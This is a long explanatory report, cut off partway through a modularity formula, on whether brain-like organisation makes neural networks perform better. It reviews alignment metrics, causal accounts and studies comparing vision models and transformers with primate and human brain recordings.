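# Does brain-like organisation make neural networks perform better, or is it a side effect of architecture and training?

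## What brain-like organisation is and how it could relate to performance

An artificial neural network is a computer program, partly inspired by the brain, that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. When neuroscientists compare a trained network with recordings from living brains, they often find a resemblance that nobody deliberately built in, and the networks that show it are often the ones that do their task well. It remains unclear whether the resemblance makes them perform better. Brain-like organisation here means any measured resemblance between a network's internal structure and a brain's, and performance means how well the network does its task. The rest of this report covers some shared terms and methods, then nine cases in which researchers have tested the link between the two.

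### Networks and their parts

A neural network is made of units, each of which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, and each later layer works on the output of the previous one. The pattern of activity that an input produces across a layer is the layer's representation of that input. Neuroscientists use the same word for the pattern of activity that a picture or a sentence evokes in a brain area.

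A network's architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers it has, what type they are, and which units feed which. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, uses attention, which computes how heavily each piece of the input (roughly, each word) draws on every other piece. Before the network has seen any data, its architecture already makes some things easier to learn than others. Machine-learning researchers call this the architecture's inductive bias.

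Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a long period of training on a broad task such as predicting the next word of internet text, and then train the network further on a narrower task. In distillation, a "student" network is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" network, and may acquire some of the teacher's internal structure as well as its answers. Pretraining and distillation can therefore change a network's performance and its internal structure at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other.

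### Four kinds of resemblance

Brain alignment is a match between a network's activity and a brain's. For example, when a network and a monkey are shown the same photographs, the activity of the network's units may predict how strongly neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, respond to each picture.

A network can also resemble a brain in its pattern of connections. Researchers can draw a graph of the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen. The nodes are brain regions, and a link joins two regions whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers can also draw a graph from a transformer's attention patterns. Topological alignment is how similar the two graphs are on statistics such as the typical number of steps between two nodes. Two graphs can be closely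 aligned even if their nodes have entirely different functions.

Topography is the spatial arrangement of cells according to what they respond to. In auditory cortex, for example, cells that prefer similar pitches lie next to each other, so the surface forms a map of pitch. Most artificial units have no comparable location. In a fully connected layer, shuffling the units along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) therefore find it hard to imagine topography emerging in a network unless a designer induces it.

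Finally, a network can have specialised parts. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human language network is anatomically separable from the systems behind other mental functions. The artificial counterpart would be a group of units whose removal damages language but spares, say, arithmetic. Removing or silencing part of a trained network to see which abilities it loses is called ablation. Modularity can be functional or structural, and neither kind guarantees the other. Functional modularity means that groups of units do different jobs, while structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups and sparse between them.

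### How researchers compare activity

xcorr's blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the standard way to compare the two. The researcher presents the same stimuli to the network and the brain and records their responses in two tables. Table X has a row for each stimulus and a column for each network unit. Table Y has the same rows, but its columns are neurons, electrodes or voxels (the small cubes into which a brain scan divides the brain). The researcher then has to compare two tables with different numbers of columns.

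One solution is linear regression. The researcher looks for a set of weights W such that XW comes as close as possible to Y, usually by minimising

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, thousands of units could fit a few hundred responses almost perfectly by chance. For the same reason, the score comes only from stimuli that were not used in the fitting.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models by such comparisons, uses a variant called partial least squares, which squeezes the units into a small number of components (25 in one common version). Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give the calculation. The images fall into ten folds. For each fold in turn, the fitted regression predicts the responses to that fold's images, and the researcher correlates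 predicted with actual responses at each recording site, then takes the median over sites:

score = (1 / noise ceiling) × average over folds of (median over sites of r)

The noise ceiling corrects for variation in how neurons respond each time an animal sees the same image. It is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials, which was 0.82 for the monkey data that Huang and colleagues used. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.50 by this ceiling gives a score of 0.61.

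Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting weights. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher computes how different the two activity patterns are, typically as 1 minus their correlation, first in the network and then in the brain. A hundred images give 4,950 pairs. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences, so a network scores well if the stimuli that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, also compares similarity structures and differs mainly in how it normalises them.

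On these scales, random numbers score about 0 and a brain compared with itself scores 1, but scores in between are harder to interpret. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching short videos. Models with different architectures, training data and objectives had statistically indistinguishable scores for most visual areas. Under linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did, but under RSA they matched it less well than other people's brains did. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that models should be judged against this similarity between brains, because a noise ceiling alone shows only how reliable the data are.

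Ordinary regression predicts brain activity from a model's units, so a model can score well even if some of its units have no counterpart in the brain. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) therefore adds reverse predictivity, which tests how well neurons predict the model's units. A model that does well only in the usual direction is a useful predictor of the brain, but this is weaker evidence of shared organisation than doing well in both directions.

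### The brain as a design guide

People who want to base AI on the brain start from the fact that brains already produce intelligence. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) write that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and probably contains very few solutions, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that a solution exists. They think neuroscience can both suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If a method performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have reason to keep working on it. They treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement.

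Another argument for brain-like organisation is that brains need less data and power than current networks and perceive more robustly. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, which would take a person some 240,000 years to read, while a person encounters only about a hundred million. Ganguli also points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can draw tens of megawatts, and that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can still make a classifier fail. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) also put robust perception high on their list of properties worth copying, but they recommend copying selectively because human minds have many faults too.

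These comparisons are slightly uneven, because Ganguli's wattage figures compare a working brain with a training run, and a child does not start from random weights. Zador and colleagues make the second point themselves, noting that the genome supplies a wiring plan that evolution has tested over many generations. They see this as another feature to copy, because networks that started with useful structure might need less data. But designers have to choose which features to copy, and they can't tell from the brain's efficiency alone which ones produce it.

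However, engineers have mostly made progress without brain-like organisation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision built in human knowledge and gained in the short term, but then lost to general methods that used more computation. He is criticising the use of designers' ideas about how minds work, so his argument applies less directly to features that neuroscientists have measured. Linsley and colleagues make a more relevant argument, attributing the progress of the decade after 2012 almost entirely to scale, helped by transformers, which suit the parallel processing of graphics chips (GPUs). Many brain-inspired designs are poorly suited to GPUs, so a brain-like feature might be a good idea in principle and still lose to other designs on current hardware.

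Supporters concede part of this. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, grants that many modern advances have no clear biological parallel. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may well keep producing gains, but think it unlikely to close the gaps in physical skill, continual learning and efficiency. They also trace the transformer's attention mechanism back to how cortex selectively allocates its resources. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show whether a network performs better *because* its organisation resembles a brain's.

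### Four causal accounts

If better models are generally more brain-like, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may be correct.

Brain-like organisation may improve performance, or solving a task may push any system towards the brain's solution. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, call the first possibility alignment-driven performance and the second performance-driven convergence. They compare convergence to the evolution of camera-like eyes, which vertebrates and cephalopods developed independently because both had to solve the problem of seeing.

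A common factor may also produce both brain-like organisation and better performance. Size is one candidate, since larger models tend to perform better and may match brains better for separate reasons. Architecture and training data are others. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that even untrained language models predicted some brain activity, that the choice of training data strongly affected the fit, and that a model's skill at predicting text was a poor guide to its fit. Resource limits are another possible factor. IAI's *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* explains that brains have to economise on material, space and time. A network under similar limits might develop both a brain-like layout and an efficient way of working.

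The remaining possibility is that the score is partly a product of the measurement, as Feghhi and Hadidi (2024) show in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other. If a researcher randomly assigns recordings to the training and test sets, close neighbours end up in both, and a feature that encodes only nearness in time can predict the test data. On the datasets they examined, such a feature beat the language models. Sentence length and position in the text explained the scores of untrained models. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used stricter controls, including random features and copies of the model's own features shifted in time. Language models beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none did they also beat the best control. However, the final comparisons relied on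 few independent recordings.

The scores do reflect something about language, however. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compares text-trained models with similar models trained on protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03, and the weakest text model scored 0.23. This comparison does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of learning the task.

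The four accounts make different predictions. A confound is a third factor that affects two quantities and so makes them correlate. A matched control is a comparison model that researchers treat the same way as the model being tested, except that they scramble or replace the brain-specific ingredient.

| Account | With confounds held fixed | During training | Under an intervention with a matched control |
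|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-likeness causes performance | More brain-like models still do better | Brain-likeness rises before performance or with it | Adding brain-likeness helps, and removing it hurts, more than the control does |
| Solving the task causes brain-likeness | Better models are still more brain-like | Brain-likeness rises with performance or after it | Changing brain-likeness alone does nothing for performance; changing the task changes brain-likeness |
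| A common factor causes both | The correlation shrinks, vanishes or reverses | Both change, in either order | Changing one leaves the other alone; changing the factor moves both |
| The score is partly an artefact | The correlation weakens once simple features of the stimuli and the signal are accounted for | The score may move without performance, and different measures may disagree | Scrambled brain data work as well as real data |

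Holding confounds fixed cannot tell the first two accounts apart, because the correlation would survive under both. Whether brain-like organisation or performance changes first is suggestive evidence at best, because a common factor can affect one sooner than the other. An intervention is the most informative test, provided the control is good. For example, if a network improves after training on brain recordings, the extra training may have helped regardless of what the recordings contained. Training a second network on the same recordings, shuffled so that they no longer match the images, would show whether it did.

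Huang and colleagues adjusted a trained vision network's weights to raise or lower its match with monkey cortex while leaving its outputs almost unchanged. The network's Brain-Score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its top answer stayed the same on at least 94% of images. Seven different architectures, scored the same way, differed by only 0.074. On images and recording sites not used to make these adjustments, the range shrank to 0.039, so some of the change was specific to the data used. Even so, a model's score can evidently change a good deal while its performance stays nearly the same.

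### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher measures the accuracy (in per cent) and brain alignment of six models. The three small models have the values (60, 0.31), (62, 0.30) and (64, 0.29), and the three large ones have (80, 0.51), (82, 0.50) and (84, 0.49).

Over all six, mean accuracy is 72 and mean alignment 0.40. Multiplying each model's two deviations from these means and adding up the products gives 5.92. The squared deviations add up to 616 for accuracy and 0.0604 for alignment, so the correlation is

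r = 5.92 / √(616 × 0.0604) ≈ 0.97

Among both the small and the large models, each two-point gain in accuracy comes with a 0.01 loss in alignment, so the correlation within each size is exactly −1. An engineer who chose the more brain-like of two equal-sized models would always get the less accurate one. Yet a scatter plot of all the models together would look like strong evidence that brain-like models perform better.

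The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two sizes, which suggests that size raises both accuracy and alignment. Size might instead improve accuracy by making models more brain-like, in which case comparing models of the same size would miss most of the effect. But we would still expect the more aligned of two equally large models to do at least slightly better, and here it does worse. With only six data points, some other difference between the models could be hiding a real benefit. To test this, a researcher would have to change only the alignment of one of the large models and measure its accuracy again.

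## Vision models: accuracy, training scale and the match to visual cortex

Neuroscientists have studied the link between performance and brain alignment longest in vision. They usually measure performance by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the percentage of unseen photographs that a network puts in the right category. The brain data usually come from the ventral stream, a chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. It starts in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex shapes such as objects and faces.

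### The early correlation

In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Yamins and colleagues soon compared such networks with recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), most influentially in a 2014 paper. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues recount in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the neurons' responses much better than earlier, hand-tuned models. In their 2025 review, Linsley and colleagues add that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. These results supported an older theory that the visual cortex is organised around object recognition, and raised the hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building more accurate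 networks.

In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues turned the comparison into a leaderboard called Brain-Score. Its main test of V4 and IT uses 2,560 images of computer-rendered objects on unrelated natural backgrounds, with recordings from 88 electrode sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Across the networks in the 2018 paper, ImageNet accuracy and the ability to predict IT responses had a correlation of 0.92, though the correlation was already weaker among the most accurate networks.

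### Signs of a reversal

Nonaka and colleagues (2021) compared 29 networks with human visual cortex using a "brain hierarchy score", which is high if a network's early layers correspond best to early visual areas and its late layers to later ones. They found that the more accurate networks had lower scores.

Linsley and colleagues went further and argued in their 2023 paper that newer networks fit IT itself less well. They first plotted the scores of 104 networks on three IT datasets from the Brain-Score website. In all three, the best match that networks reached got worse as their ImageNet accuracy rose.

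They then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording. Two monkeys each saw 14 natural photographs while electrode arrays recorded from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while the experimenters moved each photograph so that different parts fell in the neurons' field of view. This produced a map of which parts of each photograph excited the neurons. The researchers fitted each network's units to the maps for most of the photographs, then predicted the map for one they had left out. The pattern was the same as before. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet (ConvNeXt tiny) predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9% (ResNetv2-152x4). Networks trained without labels, or trained to resist misleading changes to images, did no better.

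In 2025, Linsley and colleagues reported that networks' match to inferior temporal (IT) cortex on the Brain-Score benchmark rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, then fell. At that point, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in IT responses. The researchers also tested several hundred networks from a public library on a corrected version of ImageNet, using the scores of five people as the human comparison. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

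### How the findings fit together

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the 2018 correlation covered networks from poor to good, while Linsley and colleagues describe a decline among networks that were already good. Both findings would fit a curve in which the match to visual cortex rises steeply with accuracy, then bends downward at around 70%.

The studies also measure different things. For each brain area, Brain-Score uses whichever network layer fits best, regardless of its position. A network could therefore keep a high Brain-Score even if the order of its layers didn't match the order of the visual areas, but this mismatch would lower the score that Nonaka and colleagues use. Their result is evidence that accurate networks organise their processing differently from the brain, but it doesn't imply that those networks predict any single area less well.

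It is less certain whether the fit to IT declines or only stops improving. The trend lines in the Brain-Score plots follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so a few unusual networks can change their shape. The 2023 recordings used images closer to natural viewing than Brain-Score's rendered objects, but they cover only 28 photographs and sites chosen for their response to faces.

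All of these studies also compared networks that other people had already trained. An accurate network from 2023 differs from a less accurate one from 2015 in size, architecture, training images and many other training details, and any of these could affect its match with the brain. To separate their effects, researchers have to train the networks themselves and change one factor at a time.

### Varying size and data separately

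Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks from scratch for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. The networks came from several architecture families, with a range of sizes in each. They trained each design on all of ImageNet or EcoSet (1.5 million photographs of everyday objects), and on subsets with as few as one image per category. They then scored the networks on Brain-Score's tests of V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on a behavioural test of whether the networks confused the same objects as primates did.

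With C standing for the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the two best-fitting curves were:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so neural alignment levels off at 0.48. Halving the remaining distance to that ceiling takes about 76 times as much computation. The behavioural curve has no ceiling below a perfect score, but halving the remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so the perfect score is an extrapolation far beyond any network in the study. Still, the two curves indicate that a network's mistakes can keep becoming more like a primate's after its match with the neurons has almost stopped improving.

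Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, checked whether this flattening depended on the particular recordings. They tested the same collection of networks on eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in monkey brains and two from human fMRI. The other three came from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. For each dataset they fitted the curve

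S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is the alignment score. X is the quantity under study, either the number of training images, the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts) or the amount of computation. E is the ceiling that S approaches as X grows. A sets how far below the ceiling small networks start, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks. The term 10^λ keeps the curve nearly flat while X is small, to fit architectures that need many images before their alignment begins to rise.

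Alignment rose and then levelled off on all eight datasets, with higher ceilings for fMRI and electrode recordings than for EEG and MEG. The researchers fitted the curves to their own networks, the largest of which had 304 million parameters and was trained on 1.4 million images. Twelve outside networks, some trained on more than two billion images, also followed the curves, which supports a plateau at large scale more than a steep decline.

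Adding training images improved brain alignment more than adding parameters did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated how best to divide a given amount of computation, C, between the two. In their fit, the ideal number of images grows as C^0.7 and the ideal number of parameters as C^0.3. With a hundred times as much computation, the best alignment would therefore come from using about 25 times as many images and 4 times as many parameters. The content of the images also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places aligned less well than those trained on general photographs, and training on handwritten digits barely improved alignment.

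Architecture made a large difference to how well networks matched the brain only when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the ventral stream, matched the brain well after very little training, whereas vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, matched it poorly. Gokce and colleagues found that these gaps narrowed as the training set grew and that some transformers eventually overtook CORnet-S. Brain-inspired structure thus seems to help a network match the brain with less data, though enough data can make up for its absence.

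The researchers also calculated the correlation between alignment and accuracy for 84 combinations of brain area and dataset, once for networks trained on ImageNet and once for those trained on EcoSet. All 168 correlations were positive. In one set of monkey recordings, the correlation for ImageNet networks rose from 0.62 in V1 to 0.78 in V4 and 0.82 in IT. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.72 for EcoSet, although the slope was shallower. Shen and colleagues also report a positive link in their survey of 630 models (see the section on training order).

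This result may be consistent with that of Linsley and colleagues. The 40% cut-off includes many networks well below the 70% accuracy at which the Brain-Score trend turned, so the correlation doesn't show what happens among the most accurate networks. A larger problem is that the researchers deliberately trained some networks on a few hundred images and others on more than a million. A network that has seen one photograph per category will be poor at both recognising objects and matching IT. Differences in data and size could therefore produce most of these correlations by raising both accuracy and alignment. More data might also improve alignment by improving recognition, but we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

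### The DINOv3 family

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) varied the same factors within a single type of network. DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, so researchers can train it on pictures that contain no nameable objects. They trained eight versions and compared them with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

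They used three measures. The encoding score is the usual correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. The spatial score tests whether deeper layers best match areas further from V1, and the temporal score tests whether they best match later moments in the brain's response. They used the last two scores to test the order of processing, much as Nonaka and colleagues did.

The team varied size by comparing four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images:

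| Version | Parameters | Mean encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The differences are statistically reliable but small. A network about 50 times larger scores only 11% higher. The scores are low partly because they average over many parts of the brain that respond weakly to images, although the best single location reached 0.45. Extra size helped most in areas towards the front of the brain and least in V1 and V2.

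Training had a larger effect. In the biggest version, with 7 billion parameters, the mean encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. This final score is lower than those of the four smaller networks, perhaps because the two analyses averaged over different locations. The encoding score reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Of the two scores for the order of processing, the temporal score reached that point after 0.7% and the spatial score after 4%.

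To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Training improved all three measures in every copy, so even training on pictures of cells helps a network predict human vision. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored highest on all three measures and in every brain area tested. This is good evidence that the training images themselves affect alignment, because the three copies had the same architecture, training length and number of images. It is less clear why ordinary photographs worked best, but it may be because the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, so the training pictures were similar to the test pictures.

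The DINOv3 experiment identifies several causes of brain alignment but does not show whether alignment affects performance, because it does not compare brain scores with how well each version does a visual task. It does make the older correlations harder to interpret, because engineers usually increase size, training and image variety to make networks more accurate, and all three also raise the match with the brain.

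### Untrained networks that already match cortex

An untrained network has random weights and recognises nothing, so any match between it and the brain can't be a result of solving the task. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes an experiment by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), who compared dozens of very wide untrained networks with recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks came closest when their successive layers reduced the spatial detail of the image while greatly increasing the number of features. These networks rivalled a trained AlexNet in monkey IT, but reached only about 70% of its score in the higher ventral areas of the human brain.

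Width alone does not explain the high scores, because they depended on convolution and on how the dimensions changed from layer to layer. But a very wide network gives the regression more features to use, which might raise the score whether or not the network resembles a brain. Convolution has a biological precedent, since neurons across V1 detect similar features at different positions in the visual field. AlexNet is an old and fairly inaccurate network, so rivalling it is easier than rivalling the best trained models.

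Other studies suggest that architecture accounts for more of the match in early visual areas than in late ones. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that sufficiently complex networks with random weights predicted V1 as well as trained networks did, but fell behind in higher areas. This fits Gokce and colleagues' finding that accuracy and alignment are most closely linked in areas such as IT. An earlier study, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020), concluded that architecture contributes more than learned weights even in IT, but it tested only two versions of AlexNet.

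Training also makes different architectures more alike in how well they match the brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human IT responses to 62 object images. The trained networks all predicted IT well after the researchers reweighted each network's features to fit the brain data.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* comes closer to testing whether a brain-like architecture improves performance. It describes an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered convolutional architectures and kept those whose random-weight versions best matched the brain. The resulting networks had higher alignment scores than trained classifiers, even though they were untrained. The architectures that best matched late ventral areas became competitive at classifying images once they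 were trained.

So selecting for brain alignment can lead to a useful architecture. But to show that the brain data helped, we would need a matched control, such as the same search with brain responses shuffled among the images. Without one, we can't rule out that the search may just have found architectures that produce rich and varied features, which would help both to predict neural responses and to classify photographs.

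### What an alignment score can distinguish

All of this evidence relies on alignment scores, which critics argue can't distinguish more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. Many of the 47 models that Höfling and colleagues tested had average scores inside the best model's 95% confidence interval, so they could not be separated. Under linear regression, the best models also had almost no room to improve.

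Alignment might therefore level off at high accuracy because scores on this measure have no room left to rise. The researchers tried to restore some of that room with a stricter test. They used one person's activity in a single area, such as V1, to predict another person's activity in each of 19 visual areas. The 19 scores form that area's alignment pattern. These patterns were similar from person to person but differed between areas. A model of V1 should therefore match each of the 19 areas about as well, or as poorly, as a real V1 does.

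None of the models reproduced these patterns as closely as other people's brains did. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from video and had the highest standard scores, did particularly poorly for most areas. Under linear regression, V-JEPA layers that predicted V1 well also predicted higher areas about equally well, which suggests that they hold a broad mix of features. Requiring a model to do well on both tests left far fewer candidates for most areas. The new test separates models that looked equivalent on the standard one, but the study does not examine whether more accurate models have more brain-like patterns.

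Confounds in the images are another source of doubt. If every animal in a set of photographs is furry and every vehicle is smooth, a network that detects only fur will predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to animal shapes. Höfling and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues (2022), among others, for the criticism that researchers usually infer brain-likeness from such correlations and rarely test it causally.

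The spatial maps in the 2023 paper by Linsley and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that usually accompany faces, but the best-fitting units of a highly accurate network, ResNetv2-152x4, responded strongly to the background. This mismatch would have been much harder to see in a dataset without such maps.

These objections cast more doubt on small differences in score than on large ones. The same kinds of scores differ between trained and untrained networks in higher visual areas, and between a network trained on photographs and an otherwise identical one trained on satellite images. Gokce and colleagues also repeated their analysis with RSA and CKA, which compare similarities between images, and alignment still rose with scale. The trend was clear when they mapped each network's features onto the brain responses before comparing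 them, and weaker when they compared the raw features. But a difference of a few hundredths between two modern networks is poor evidence that one works more like a brain, and the dispute over whether alignment has levelled off or fallen depends partly on differences of that size.

### Accuracy with training data held fixed

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoided two of these problems by holding the training data fixed and comparing only the information useful for recognising objects. They compared 43 networks, all trained on the standard ImageNet collection, with V4 and IT activity in two monkeys looking at rendered objects from eight categories.

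For a pair of categories such as cars and faces, the method finds the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction measures how strongly the activity favours "car" over "face". The researchers compute the same measure from a monkey's neurons and correlate the two sets of values across images of the same category. The correlation is high if the cars that score as least car-like in the network also score as least car-like in the monkey's neurons. Two systems can classify equally well and still have a low correlation, because different images may be difficult for each.

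After correction for noise, the correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between networks and monkeys, so the networks' match still had plenty of room to improve. Yet networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match. Networks trained on larger image collections didn't match the monkeys any better.

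This is the clearest evidence against a general link between accuracy and brain alignment, but the 43 networks, though trained on the same images, differed in size, architecture and training method. Qian and colleagues also took each network's responses from its second-to-last layer, whereas Brain-Score uses the layer that fits best. The final layers of more accurate networks may be more closely adapted to ImageNet's categories, while an earlier layer remains a good match for IT.

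In 2025, Linsley and colleagues used statistics to estimate how much ImageNet accuracy, number of parameters, number of layers, architecture type and training data each contributed to a network's match with IT. Among networks below the turning point, both accuracy and the amount of training data were related to alignment. Among networks above it, no design feature, including size, architecture and training data, explained the differences in alignment. Their categories for training data were broad, so the analysis held data only roughly fixed.

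Researchers can also raise alignment directly. In the 2023 paper, Linsley and colleagues retrained six architectures with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It uses data from an online game in which people marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures that they considered important for recognising the object. Training penalises a network for wrong answers and for basing its answers on different parts of the picture from those people marked. The resulting networks predicted IT responses in both monkeys significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, and earlier work had found that the method did not reduce accuracy.

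The harmonizer experiment suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and alignment comes from how engineers train networks and can be avoided. It gives little evidence that better alignment causes better recognition, since the reported benefit is a closer match to the brain at similar accuracy. It also lacks a control in which networks learn from scrambled importance maps, so the extra training signal might help for reasons unrelated to human vision. Gokce and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy when they tuned networks directly on brain recordings, a method discussed in a later section.

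The evidence supports a weak version of the claim that more accurate networks match visual cortex better. Learning to recognise everyday objects makes a network match the higher visual areas more closely. Among networks with low or moderate accuracy, the more accurate ones tend to match better, though much of that difference probably comes from the amount of training data. Among networks that already recognise objects well, greater accuracy no longer predicts a better match, and on the measure that focuses on the task itself, it predicts a worse one. No study here compared networks that differ in accuracy but share the same size, architecture and training data, so none tested the claim strictly.

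## Attention patterns in 151 transformers compared with brain networks

The vision studies compared activity, so the researchers had to show the network and the brain the same pictures. That isn't possible with a language model that accepts only text. In *A Unified Geometric Space Bridging AI Models and the Human Brain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared patterns of connection instead. They turned 62,480 attention heads from 151 transformers into graphs and measured how closely each graph resembled networks in the resting human brain. This resemblance, called topological alignment, can be measured without shared input, so vision models, language models and multimodal models (which take both pictures and text) can be placed on one scale. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the more brain-like vision models were more accurate, but 30 models were too few to settle the question.

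### From attention heads to graphs

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) describes a common vision transformer design that divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model adds a 197th item, the class token, which gathers the information for the final answer. A language model handles words or parts of words much as a vision transformer handles patches.

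Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three lists of numbers from every item: a query, a key and a value. To find how heavily item A should draw on item B, the head multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It converts A's results for all items into weights that sum to 1, then uses those weights to average the items' values. For 197 items, the weights fill a table of 197 rows and 197 columns.

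Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so designers add a positional embedding to each patch, a list of numbers that identifies its place in the picture. A head's weights normally depend on both what the patches contain and where they are. Chen and colleagues left out the content and calculated the weights from the positions alone:

A = softmax[(PW_Q(PW_K)ᵀ + R) / √d]

P holds one positional embedding per row. W_Q and W_K are the head's learned weights for computing queries and keys, and d is the length of a query. R adjusts for the distance between two positions in some models and is zero in the others. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. The result shows how strongly each position would draw on every other position if the head used only positional information.

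This shortcut assumes that position largely determines how a head arranges its attention. The assumption is most plausible in the first layer, where the input is patch content plus a positional embedding. Heads in later layers receive input in which earlier layers have already mixed position and content.

The researchers turn the table into a graph by treating positions as nodes and attention weights as links. They rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1, then average the two weights between each pair of positions so that each link is equally strong in both directions.

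### Seven brain networks and five statistics

The brain graphs come from fMRI scans of 1,042 resting adults aged 18 to 35. The researchers divided the cortex into 136 regions, calculated how closely the activity of each pair rose and fell together, and averaged the results across participants. They then sorted the regions into the seven standard intrinsic connectivity networks, which are sets of regions with similar patterns of activity at rest. These are the visual, somatomotor (touch and movement), dorsal attention (deliberate focus), ventral attention (noticing what stands out), frontoparietal (control and task switching), default mode (self-related thought and meaning) and limbic networks.

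Five statistics summarise each graph:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average clustering coefficient | How often two neighbours of a node also connect to each other |
| Modularity | How much stronger the links within groups of nodes are than chance would produce |
| Standard deviation of degree | How unevenly link strength is spread over the nodes; hubs raise it |
| Average shortest path length | How far apart two nodes typically are, if a strong link counts as a short distance |
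| Global efficiency | The average of 1 divided by the shortest distance between two nodes |

Modularity, for example, is

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (W_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

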